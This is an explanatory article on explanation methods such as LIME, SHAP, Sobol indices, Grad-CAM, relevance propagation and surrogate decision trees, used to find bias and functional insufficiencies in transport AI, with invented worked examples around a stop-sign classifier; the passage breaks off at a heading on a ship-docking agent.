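# Explaining algorithms in safety-critical transport to detect bias and malfunction

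## What does it mean to extract part of an algorithm's logic, and why do it in transport?

Explainability, or explicability, is the extent to which people can state the factors behind an algorithm's output in terms they understand. *Governing Transport in the Algorithmic Age* (2019), a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, illustrates the idea with a road sign. A program correctly labels a camera image "stop sign". An explanation might show that the label depended on the shape of the sign and the outlines of its letters, or that it depended mostly on the trees behind the sign. In the second case, the program is right for the wrong reason, and its accuracy score would not reveal the problem if the test photographs also had trees in them.

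The example is hypothetical, and the Forum acknowledged that trees might really help predict where stop signs stand. Even so, a vehicle should not brake because it sees trees. Engineers call a pattern in the training data a spurious correlation when a model relies on it although it has no bearing on the task. A vehicle that depends on such a pattern will do well until it reaches a street where the pattern does not hold. Cars, ships, trains and aircraft increasingly rely on software that engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule. Explanation methods are calculations that recover part of what the software has learned from those examples.

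The word "explicability" entered AI ethics in 2018, when a group of scholars compared six sets of AI principles and added it to four principles borrowed from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). They meant it to cover both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

### Why the code reveals so little

In conventional software, a programmer writes explicit rules, such as sounding a warning if the speed passes a limit. An auditor who finds a rule can check it. A learned model contains no such rules. It is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers. For a sign classifier, people first label a large collection of photographs. A training program runs each photograph through the formula, compares the result with the human label, and works backwards through the formula to adjust the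 numbers slightly in whatever direction would have made the error smaller. After enough rounds, the formula labels new photographs well, but no single number has to correspond to "red" or "octagon".

In a vehicle, this formula is one step in a longer process, which the International Transport Forum describes using the example of a stop sign. The camera produces an image file, software converts the file into a grid of pixel values, and the model uses the grid to calculate the probability that the object is of a kind it has learned to recognize. If the probability for "stop sign" passes a threshold, the label goes to the vehicle's control software, which applies the brakes. An engineer can read all of these steps in the source code, including the threshold, but not why one arrangement of pixels scores high and another low, because that depends on the numbers the model learned in training and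 the photographs it learned them from.

Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2019), in *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the European Parliament, distinguish transparency from explainability. They use transparency to mean that someone, perhaps only an auditor, has access to the code, design documents, parameters and training data. Explainability requires information beyond the system itself, so a manufacturer could give a regulator everything it has without helping the regulator understand the system's decisions.

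There are also practical obstacles to examining the code directly. Automated driving software has over a hundred million lines of code, according to the International Transport Forum, and its parts interact in ways that a reader of any one part would miss. Outside aviation and crash investigation, few public authorities employ people who can read raw code. Companies also object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. The Forum thought this objection overstated, since regulators already handle confidential commercial information in other fields. But it concluded that open access to code might achieve little, with a possible exception for components that contain no AI and whose failure could kill or injure someone.

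### What inputs and outputs can show

An engineer can also investigate a model without reading its code, by changing the input and observing how the output changes. Suppose the engineer takes the photograph of the stop sign, paints out the trees and runs the classifier again. If the probability of "stop sign" falls sharply, the trees affected the result. If the engineer instead paints out the sign, leaves the trees and still gets the label, that is stronger evidence against the classifier.

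The test extracts only part of the model's logic. It shows that the output depends on the trees in this photograph, under these alterations. It doesn't show how the formula combines the pixels, and the result may not hold for untested photographs. The standard definition of explainability, which the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) adopts in its glossary, requires an account of only the "important factors" behind a result.

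Castelluccia and Le Métayer call this the black-box approach and note that it is the only one available when a system's owner refuses to cooperate. LIME and SHAP, two widely used calculations that score the influence of each input, can work this way. An investigator with access to the inside of the model can also analyse its internal values, which Castelluccia and Le Métayer call the white-box approach. Both approaches explain the model after it is built, so their explanations are called post-hoc. The alternative is to design the model so that people can follow it, or so that it produces an explanation with each output.

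Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the label on one photograph. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs. After a crash, investigators want a local explanation of why the car failed to brake at that junction. An authority deciding whether to let the car on the road would rather have a global explanation, which is harder to get. One photograph in which the trees mattered does not establish that the classifier relies on trees in general, but a few thousand such photographs, chosen to represent the roads where the car will drive, would make a fair case.

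An explanation applies only to the version of the model that was probed. Developers update driving software, so an investigator who queries the current version may learn little about the one that was running at the time of a crash. The International Transport Forum raised this problem for one family of methods and proposed either computing explanations while the system runs and storing them, or keeping a copy of the model as it was at the time.

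### Four qualities of an explanation

Two explanations of the same decision can differ a good deal in their usefulness. The International Transport Forum lists four qualities to look for, which it takes from Castelluccia and Le Métayer:

- Intelligibility is whether a person can understand the explanation. Researchers often estimate it from size, for instance by counting the rules or the levels in a decision tree, but the Forum notes that only experiments can measure it exactly.
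- Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what the model actually does. An explanation that credits the shape of the sign, when the trees drove the output, has low fidelity however sensible it sounds.
- Precision is the level of detail. "The background mattered" is less precise than a score for every patch of the image.
- Completeness is whether the explanation covers all the relevant factors or only some. An account that correctly names the trees but leaves out an equally influential lamp post is faithful as far as it goes, and incomplete.

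Castelluccia and Le Métayer warn that making an explanation more accurate and precise may also make it harder to understand. For example, a list of ten thousand pixel scores is precise but hard to interpret. The right balance depends on the reader. An engineer looking for a defect can handle far more detail than a passenger who wants to know why the car stopped.

Low fidelity seems the most dangerous of the four failings in safety work. Readers can tell when an explanation is confusing or vague, but they can't tell from a clear explanation that it is wrong. An engineer who believes a wrong one may approve the tree-dependent classifier with more confidence than before. The Forum wanted explanations to hold for the whole system, but it conceded that many methods are accurate only locally, around one output at a time.

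### Bias in people's treatment and bias in data

"Bias" refers to two separate problems in this field. One is unequal performance across groups of people. Automated cars have to detect pedestrians, for example, and the International Transport Forum cites a comparison in which detectors missed children more often than adults. Average accuracy can hide a gap like this. Castelluccia and Le Métayer give a toy example of a classifier that makes no errors on the majority but gets only half of a small minority right. If the minority were 5% of people, overall accuracy would still be 97.5%.

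The other problem is skewed data that make a system unreliable in some conditions, regardless of who is on the road. The Forum's 2019 report gives the example of a self-driving bus that has learned to drive in a warm, temperate climate and then encounters snow and fog. The 2025 report describes a company that does most of its testing in a neighbourhood where testing is cheap, so its vehicles drive less well in the places they serve. Skewed data, in this sense, are data that do not match the system's operational design domain, the engineering term for the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated system should work.

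Both problems can come from having too few examples of something, but they require different checks. To find unequal performance, an auditor has to know who appears in the test images and compare error rates between groups. Finding skewed data involves comparing the training set with the operational design domain, which doesn't require knowing anyone's age or skin colour. The tree-dependent classifier is a case of skewed data, perhaps because most of the signs in its training photographs stood on leafy streets. It could also perform unequally if poorer people live on the streets without trees.

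### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Malfunctions also come in two kinds. A technical fault is a failed part or a programming error. The International Transport Forum's examples are a lost signal from the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), a damaged brake line, a short-circuited chip and a failed bolt. A functional insufficiency is a dangerous shortcoming in a system that is working as built. The Forum's example is a fault-free automated car that turns into a bicycle lane.

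The distinction appears in ISO/PAS 8800, a safety specification for AI in road vehicles, which is quoted in *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), a paper on which types of explanation suit each stage of safety work. In that specification, a triggering condition activates either a fault or a functional insufficiency, which causes an error in the AI that can spread through the rest of the system. The stop-sign classifier's reliance on trees is a functional insufficiency rather than a fault, because every component in the car is in working order. A street without trees is the triggering condition, and the missed sign is the error, which spreads when the braking software receives no label.

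Explanations are most useful in cases like this one, where no component is defective. A self-test can detect a dead sensor, but no component test can detect a reliance on trees. Driving the car down a treeless street would reveal it, but only if somebody thought to try. The International Transport Forum doubts that testing will reliably find such problems, because even billions of kilometres on real roads would not guarantee that nearly every safety-relevant event had occurred, and because manufacturers may be tempted to tune their vehicles to a fixed list of test scenarios. An explanation can reveal the reliance on trees from photographs that all contain trees, before the car drives down a street without them.

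Extracting part of an algorithm's logic is worth the effort in transport for several reasons. The people at risk include bystanders who never agreed to ride in the vehicle. Unlike a flaw in one driver's habits, which endangers the people near that driver, a flaw in a driving model recurs in every vehicle that runs it, though one software update can also correct them all. After a crash, investigators can question a human driver, and courts and insurers have long experience weighing the answers. The Forum's 2019 report raised the concern that learned systems might provide no comparable account, which could make a breakdown impossible to trace or fix.

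The balance varies by mode. Participants in the roundtable behind the 2025 report observed that railways are a simpler environment than city streets. They added that a derailment can do far more harm than a car crash, so there may be less tolerance for flawed AI on railways. Ships away from the coast have few visual cues, and waves and wind disturb their position and movement. Road vehicles have the most complicated surroundings.

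### What the International Transport Forum recommended

The 2019 report grew out of a December 2018 workshop. The Forum's Corporate Partnership Board, whose members included Uber, Waymo, Toyota and Bosch, funded it. Several of the report's ten recommendations concern government work in general, such as training officials to understand algorithms and publishing traffic rules in a form that software can read. Others deal directly with explanation. The Forum wanted oversight to increase with the harm an algorithm could do. It wanted developers to design potentially harmful systems to be auditable, for example by providing a readable summary of what the code does without revealing the source code. It also asked authorities to compare algorithms with the human decision-makers they would replace.

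The Forum argued in the report that assessment should "go beyond transparency and explainability", because people may be unable to follow the logic of some AI systems at all. A rule requiring explanations of such systems would be hard to satisfy. The Forum preferred to make explanation one part of a wider scheme of accountability, in which whoever deploys a system is legally responsible for its decisions and authorities judge the system by its observable effects. This is sensible, since a crash victim has a claim whether or not anyone can explain the model. But liability only determines who pays, and engineers still need to know what went wrong to prevent the next crash. The Forum's own idea of accountability also included finding and correcting harmful outcomes quickly.

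The 2025 report on automated vehicles, which draws on a January 2023 roundtable, lists ensuring that AI "remains explainable" among its main recommendations to authorities. It says developers should design systems in a way that explains how particular inputs lead to particular decisions, so that known risks do not return. The 2019 report had described explainability by design as one strategy for high-stakes uses. The 2025 report goes further and favours guiding industry towards models that are explainable from the outset over trying to explain black boxes afterwards. This is partly because knowing which part of an image mattered does not explain why it mattered. As an example, the report reproduces a case in which nearly the same region of a picture supported two entirely different labels.

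The 2025 report does not settle whether this reduces performance. One chapter presents explainability as falling while the performance of AI techniques rises, much as the Forum had suggested in 2019. Another records the roundtable's view that the two need not conflict. The report also repeats the earlier advice to place explainability within a broader accountability framework, so the Forum has changed its priorities but kept its older position. One drawback the report identifies is that explainable designs may expose a developer's intellectual property during a crash investigation. It suggests that an independent regulator or another third party manage such investigations and disclose no more data than safety requires.

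## How is the influence of each input on a decision calculated?

If an engineer paints the trees out of a photograph of a road sign and runs the classifier again, the change in the output shows the effect of removing the trees from that one picture. Comparing the influence of the trees, the sign's shape and its lettering takes more runs, including some with several parts hidden at once, because the effect of hiding one part can depend on what else is visible. An attribution summarizes the results of all these runs as one score per input.

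The table below gives invented results for the stop-sign classifier. The engineer divided a photograph into three parts, showed the classifier every combination of them, and recorded the probability it assigned to "stop sign" each time.

| Visible parts | Probability of "stop sign" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Shape | 0.40 |
| Lettering | 0.30 |
| Trees | 0.50 |
| Shape and lettering | 0.60 |
| Shape and trees | 0.80 |
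| Lettering and trees | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The obvious calculation, occlusion, hides one part of the whole photograph at a time and measures how much the probability falls. Hiding the trees lowers it by 0.30, hiding the shape by 0.20 and hiding the lettering by 0.10. These falls total 0.60, but the three parts together raise the probability by 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90. The total is too low because each part adds less when the other two are already visible. The error can be much larger, as in the example of a face given by Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. Hiding an eye or the mouth may barely change a classifier's output, while hiding both changes it a lot, so an engineer who tested only single removals would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

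### LIME: a simple model fitted around one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method they called Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, or LIME. It rests on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. For a photograph, the calculation goes as follows:

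1. Software divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. It makes a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. The classifier processes every copy, and the software records the probability it returns.
4. Each copy receives a weight according to how closely it resembles the original.
5. The software fits a linear model that predicts the probability from which patches are visible. The coefficient of each patch is its score.

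Ribeiro and colleagues write the objective as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the classifier, x is the photograph and G is the set of simple models to choose from. The term L measures how badly a simple model g imitates the classifier near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

In this sum, z is an altered copy and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches appear in that copy. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The other term, Ω, penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues used it as a hard limit on the number of patches, which was ten in their image examples.

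The invented table has only eight combinations, so the engineer can use all of them instead of a random sample. If every combination counts equally, the best linear fit gives the trees 0.375, the shape 0.275 and the lettering 0.175. If the engineer instead halves a copy's weight for each part it hides, the scores fall to 0.356, 0.256 and 0.156. The classifier is the same in both cases, and the scores differ only because the definition of "near" changed. The shift is small because the classifier's output is close to a sum of separate contributions from each part. It would be larger for a model with stronger interactions between the parts.

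LIME is a black-box method that runs the model many times to explain one decision. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain a prediction from a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees, here 1,000), which took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop. For Google's Inception image network, each explanation took about ten minutes. Newer hardware is faster, but thousands of runs per decision is still a lot for a vehicle that makes several decisions a second.

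Besides the width σ, the engineer chooses how to divide the picture into patches and what to put in place of a hidden patch. Grey is not a neutral replacement in a road scene because it might pass for tarmac. Random sampling also affects the scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the procedure for fitting a LIME explanation itself adds uncertainty, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation before interpreting a small difference between two scores. Some behaviour also doesn't depend on any particular part of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain. Fog would pose the same difficulty for a driving model.

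They also tested whether LIME explanations help people spot a bad model, in a set-up much like the trees behind the stop sign. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The ten included one husky classified as a wolf and one wolf classified as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After the students saw the LIME explanations for the same pictures, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The test was easy because the classifier relied on a single strong shortcut that was visible in the pictures, but many students had not worked out the cause of the two mistakes before seeing the explanations.

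### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus one score for each input. They listed three properties that these scores should have. The scores and the base value should add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy). An absent input should score zero (missingness). If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, that input's score should not go down (consistency). The equal-weight fit above lacks local accuracy because it predicts 0.95 for the whole photograph, while the classifier returns 0.90.

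Only one set of scores has all three properties. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a team among its members. For input i out of M inputs, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every subset S of the other inputs, including the empty one. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the output when input i is added to S. The result is the average change in the output when i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one by one.

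For the trees in the invented example, the sum has four terms:

- Added to nothing, the trees raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.50. The gain of 0.40 has weight 1/3 and contributes 0.133.
- Added to the shape, they raise it from 0.40 to 0.80. The gain of 0.40 has weight 1/6 and contributes 0.067.
- Added to the lettering, they raise it from 0.30 to 0.70. The gain of 0.40 has weight 1/6 and contributes 0.067.
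- Added to the shape and lettering together, they raise it from 0.60 to 0.90. The gain of 0.30 has weight 1/3 and contributes 0.100.

The total is 0.367. The same arithmetic gives 0.267 for the shape and 0.167 for the lettering, and the three values add up to 0.80, the difference between 0.10 and 0.90.

This should alarm an engineer, because the trees have no bearing on whether the object is a stop sign, yet they account for 46% of the rise in probability, more than either feature of the sign itself. If the car brakes only at a probability of 0.70 or above, it will drive past a visible stop sign on a treeless street, where the table gives a probability of 0.60. It will also brake for trees with some similar lettering nearby, such as a shop sign, which reach 0.70. The Shapley values do not show these two failures directly, because they average over all combinations, but the large value for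 trees gives the engineer a reason to check what happens without them.

With three inputs, the whole table is easy to read, but each extra input doubles its length. A photograph cut into 50 patches has 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, and running the model on all of them at a thousand runs a second would take more than 35,000 years. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's name for Shapley values applied to a model's predictions and for a family of ways to approximate them.

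One approximation draws random orderings of the M inputs, reveals the inputs one at a time in each order, and averages the change in output that each input causes. It needs M + 1 model runs per ordering and becomes more accurate with more orderings. Lundberg and Lee's own method, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a different weighting. A copy that shows s of the M inputs gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs from M. The weight is infinite when all inputs are hidden or all are shown, so the linear fit must match the model exactly in those two cases. With this weighting and no penalty for complexity, a fit over all combinations of inputs reproduces the Shapley values. In practice the software fits a sample of the combinations, and it needs fewer runs than random orderings for similar accuracy. Both methods need only the model's inputs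 and outputs.

For models built from decision trees, anyone with access to the trees can calculate each input's influence exactly with much less computation. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents Tree SHAP, which uses the fact that a decision tree sorts inputs into a limited number of end points, or leaves. For T trees with up to L leaves, a maximum depth of D and M inputs, the work grows as T·L·D² instead of T·L·M·2^M. For 100 trees with 32 leaves, a depth of five and 30 inputs, that is 80,000 units of work instead of about 100 trillion.

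The hardest choice is still how to define a missing input, since few models accept a blank. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages the model's output over the values the missing inputs would plausibly take, given the known ones. This is hard to estimate, so software usually draws the missing values from the data at random, as if the inputs were independent, or substitutes the inputs' average values. Random draws can create situations that never occur, such as a lorry doing 110 km/h in a car park, and the scores then partly reflect the model's output in those situations. Two engineers who fill the gaps differently can get different Shapley values for the same decision, even though each set is the only correct answer for its own definition of "missing".

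SHAP suits models with named inputs, which are common in aviation. *A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification* (2025) describes a system that classifies flights by how closely they kept to a continuous descent, meaning one without level stretches. It uses weather records and the broadcast positions of 1,094 flights into Doha. SHAP ranks the features, and the system builds readable rules from the top-ranked ones. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026) reviews work by other researchers who applied SHAP to a model that predicts runway conditions, including temperature and contamination, and to one that helps choose which runways to use.

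### Sobol indices: shares of the variation

Fel and colleagues borrowed a different way of dividing the credit from engineering, where analysts have long used it to study physical simulations. The software varies all the inputs at random and calculates how much of the resulting variation in output is due to each. The first-order Sobol index of an input is the share it explains by itself:

Sᵢ = Var( E[f | Xᵢ] ) / Var(f)

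The total index also counts every interaction that involves the input. It is the share of the total variation that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are fixed. If the total index is much larger than the first-order index, the input matters mainly in combination with others, which a single Shapley value cannot show. In the invented table, with each part hidden half the time, the trees have a first-order index of 0.56 and a total index of 0.57, so their influence hardly depends on the sign.

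For images, Fel and colleagues fade patches by varying amounts towards a baseline such as black, rather than just switching them on and off. They choose combinations that cover the possibilities evenly. They report explanations as good as or better than those of comparable methods, with roughly half as many runs of the model. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and its results depend on the baseline and on how the engineer divides the image.

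### How an average can hide a dangerous subgroup

LIME and SHAP explain one decision at a time. To see how a model responds to one input across a whole dataset, analysts often draw a partial dependence plot. They take every record in the data, set the chosen input to the same value in all of them, run the model and average the outputs. Then they move to the next value and repeat. For an input x and the remaining inputs c₁ to c_N of N records, the height of the curve is

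f̄(x) = (1/N) · Σ f(x, cᵢ)

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) showed in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* how the average in a partial dependence plot can mislead. They trained a model on 1,000 simulated records in which one input had a strong positive effect on the outcome when a second input was above zero, and an equally strong negative effect when the second was below zero. The partial dependence plot was nearly flat, suggesting that the first input did not matter. They then used an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws one curve per record without averaging. The curves for the simulated data formed two groups, one rising and one falling.

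Suppose a pedestrian detector's confidence is plotted against the fading light at dusk. For 95% of pedestrians, its confidence rises by 0.02 as the street lamps come on, while for the 5% in dark clothing it drops by 0.30. The average rises by 0.004, so an engineer reading the partial dependence plot would conclude that dusk is harmless, although the detector has become much less confident about the people most at risk. The individual curves would show a small group falling steeply. Goldstein and colleagues suggest starting all the curves from the same point, so that differences in level do not obscure differences in direction, and colouring them by a second input, such as clothing, to show which pedestrians are in the group.

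To draw either plot, an analyst needs a set of representative records and must be able to run the model on them. With 1,000 records and 50 values of the input, the plots take 50,000 runs. A subgroup that is missing from the records will also be missing from the plot. Setting one input to the same value in every record also creates impossible combinations, like the lorry in the car park, although an analyst can mark each record's actual value on its individual curve. The plots work for inputs such as speed, distance or light level, but not for single pixels, which mean nothing on their own.

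### Heatmaps from inside a neural network

Someone with access to a neural network's internal values can compute an attribution for an image in far fewer runs. The backward pass used to adjust the network's numbers during training can continue back to the image and calculate how the score for "stop sign" would change if each pixel changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and a map of its size at every pixel is a saliency map. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass.

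Plain gradients tend to produce noisy maps, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. They also describe only the effect of tiny changes. When a classifier is almost certain, slightly altering the sign may not change the score, in which case the gradient is close to zero even at the pixels that produced the certainty. Integrated Gradients addresses this by fading the image in from a baseline, often solid black, and accumulating the gradients along the way. It takes one backward pass per step and brings back the problem of the baseline, because a pixel that already matches the baseline scores zero. A black baseline can therefore assign no influence to a black tyre.

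Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided single pixels altogether. Their method applies to convolutional networks, in which each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps. Each map records where in the image the network has detected some pattern, and in the last such layer the patterns are often recognisable parts of objects. Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every map, and averages the gradients within each map to get a weight:

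αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

where y is the score for "stop sign", Aₖ(i, j) is the cell in row i and column j of map k, and Z is the number of cells. It then adds the maps together according to their weights and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

The calculation needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result was a 14-by-14 grid, which software enlarged to cover the photograph. A grid of this size is fine enough to tell the sign from the trees but not one letter from the next. The map depends on which layer is chosen, and it shows evidence for the label but not against it, because the method discards negative totals.

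A heatmap also cannot show causes that lie outside the image being classified. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network trained on images with an artificial patch learned to use the patch as a shortcut, then misclassified a photograph of a sheep that had no patch. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, but the cause of the error was in the training images.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

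Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treated the output score as a quantity to hand back through the network without losing any of it. The output unit starts with all the relevance. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed, until it reaches the pixels. If unit k has relevance Rₖ, and unit i fed it the activation aᵢ multiplied by the connection weight wᵢₖ, then unit i receives

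Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σ aₕwₕₖ

where the sum covers all the units h that feed k. To take invented numbers, let a unit with relevance 0.90 have three inputs that contributed 4, 2 and −1. The contributions add up to 5, so the inputs receive 0.72, 0.36 and −0.18, which again add up to 0.90. The negative share marks evidence against the label, which Grad-CAM would have dropped.

The formula fails when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the third input had contributed −5.9, the sum would be 0.1 and the shares would be 36, 18 and −53.1. These still add up to 0.90, but they are useless as an explanation. A common fix adds a small constant to the size of the denominator, but this loses some of the relevance. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists other rules, which differ in how sparse the heatmap is and how much negative evidence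 it keeps. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes using different rules in different layers of one network.

Bach and colleagues defined relevance propagation as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, and pointed out that different solutions may satisfy them. One of their examples conserves relevance perfectly but gives every input the same sign as the output, which is seldom realistic. So the fact that the scores add up is no evidence that they are right. Relevance propagation takes about as much computation as a gradient but requires full access to the network and suitable rules for each type of layer.

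### Attribution applied to driving models

Recent driving systems often use an end-to-end planner, a single network that turns camera images into a planned path. Because the output is a path rather than a label such as "stop sign", researchers have to attribute the path itself to inputs from several cameras at once. *TuringPAI* (2026), a paper on AI models that run on a vehicle's own computer, uses Integrated Gradients over seven cameras to compare two versions of a driving model. In a daytime left turn, both versions' attribution maps highlight the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. The paper compares the maps by eye, and a few sensible-looking pictures are weak evidence of how a planner will behave across millions of scenes.

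Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested whether attribution maps could predict which plans would be bad. They divided the images from six cameras into superpixels and searched for regions that together would keep the planned path nearly the same if the planner received nothing else, and would change it greatly if removed. They ran the search on three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, using 150 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They reasoned that a planner that relied on a few small regions would be fragile, so they summarised each map by how concentrated it was overall, how widely it spread within each camera's view, and how unevenly it was divided among the cameras.

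The three summaries helped predict which plans were risky. Yang and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. Given one plan that would hit something and one that would not, the model rated the colliding plan riskier 76% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number and layout of objects in the scene gave only 55% to 61%, so the maps did not just measure how busy the street was. When the researchers flagged the riskiest tenth of plans, 40% to 42% of those were among the tenth that strayed furthest from the human driver's path. That is about four times the 10% expected by chance, but most of the flags were still false alarms and most of the worst plans went unflagged.

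These tests all used recordings, so no car acted on any plan, and a "collision" meant a planned path that overlapped an obstacle in the data. The method is also too slow for use on the road for now, since one explanation took about 174 seconds for GenAD and 1,270 for UniAD. The results also depended on the choice of method. With RISE, an older technique that hides random regions, the average for collisions fell from 77% to 67% when the researchers fitted and tested on all the scenes.

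Attribution can measure the influence of a network's internal features as well as that of pixels. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) trained an additional layer to rewrite the internal values of two planners, iPAD and GTRS, as a list of separate features, many of which had a recognisable meaning, such as "car ahead" or "yellow road markings at a left turn". They used relevance propagation to score each feature's influence on the chosen path and trace it back to the camera images, but they warn that the resulting maps can be misleading. A feature may represent lighting or weather, which has no specific location, or the car's own speed, which is not in the image. In GTRS, the structure of the network also produced strong relevance in the centre of the image that could obscure the real signal.

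The researchers got more definite findings by changing the inputs and internal features directly. Removing iPAD's rear camera did not alter the features, and they found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. The planner had apparently learned to drive without using the rear view, and they suspect that other models trained on the same recordings have too. GTRS scores each possible path separately for collisions, progress, obeying traffic lights and other criteria, so they replaced individual features with their average values and recorded which scores changed. The "car ahead" features affected the traffic-light score. In the recordings, a car close in front often meant there was a junction, so the planner had learned to treat the car as evidence about the light. An ordinary heatmap would have been unlikely to expose this, because a planner should respond to the car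 in front anyway.

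## Can a simpler, readable model stand in for the algorithm?

LIME fits a simple model around one decision. A surrogate model covers the algorithm's whole range of inputs: engineers train a simpler model to imitate the original everywhere, then read the imitation. They usually proceed as follows:

1. They run the original algorithm in many situations, on recorded data or in a simulator.
2. They record each situation and the decision the algorithm made.
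3. They train a readable model, such as a decision tree or a rule list, to predict those decisions. The target is the algorithm's decision, whether or not it was right.
4. They run both models on fresh situations and count how often the two agree.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the nearest obstacle is closer than 20 metres. Each path ends in a leaf that gives the decision. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies determines the decision. The standard method for building a tree, known as CART, picks the test that best separates the recorded decisions, splits the data in two and repeats the search on each part. It never goes back to change an earlier test, so it can miss a better tree that starts with a test that separates the decisions less well.

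### Measuring fidelity

The usual measure of fidelity is the share of fresh situations in which the two models agree:

Fidelity = (1/N) · Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here, f is the original algorithm, g is the surrogate, and x₁ to x_N are the fresh situations. The term 1[…] equals one when the decisions match and zero when they differ.

This average can hide a complete failure. Suppose engineers test a surrogate for a braking algorithm on 1,000 invented situations:

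| Situation | Cases | Algorithm | Surrogate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 970 | Keeps going | Keeps going | 100% |
| Pedestrian steps out | 30 | Brakes | Keeps going | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | | | 97% |

The surrogate in the table is a decision tree with one leaf, so it predicts "keep going" in every situation. Its fidelity is 97%, but it is wrong about every pedestrian. Measuring fidelity separately for each kind of situation would expose the problem, provided somebody chose the right situations to separate. Measuring it by group can also show whether a surrogate is less faithful for some groups of people.

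In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that steer a team of simulated drones around a grid in search of targets, then checked where the two disagreed. With five drones, the trees matched 97.9% of the networks' decisions. About two thirds of the disagreements occurred when a drone had three or more neighbours in radio range, and only 7% when another drone was within two cells. That is reassuring, but 7% is a share of the disagreements, not an error rate. If drones are rarely that close together, the trees could still differ from the networks in a large share of those moments.

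High fidelity gives little protection on its own. Farooq and Iqbal derived a worst-case bound on the probability of a bad event under the original network:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H · ε

where H is the number of steps in a run and ε is the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 0.021, the bound adds 4.2 to the tree's collision probability. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. They therefore simulated the networks directly and found collisions in 0.2% of runs, against the 0.3% they had calculated from the trees. The estimates for capturing every target were further apart, at 48.2% and 43.8%.

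Fidelity also depends on the surrogate's inputs. Trees that used only the drones' 14 raw observations reached 78.2%. Adding 50 quantities that the researchers designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this further. Making a surrogate larger doesn't always improve fidelity. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a study of electricity networks, a tree with 100 leaves agreed with the original in 78.3% of states, while a forest of 100 much bigger trees agreed in 63.3%.

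### A tree that imitates a ship-docking agent

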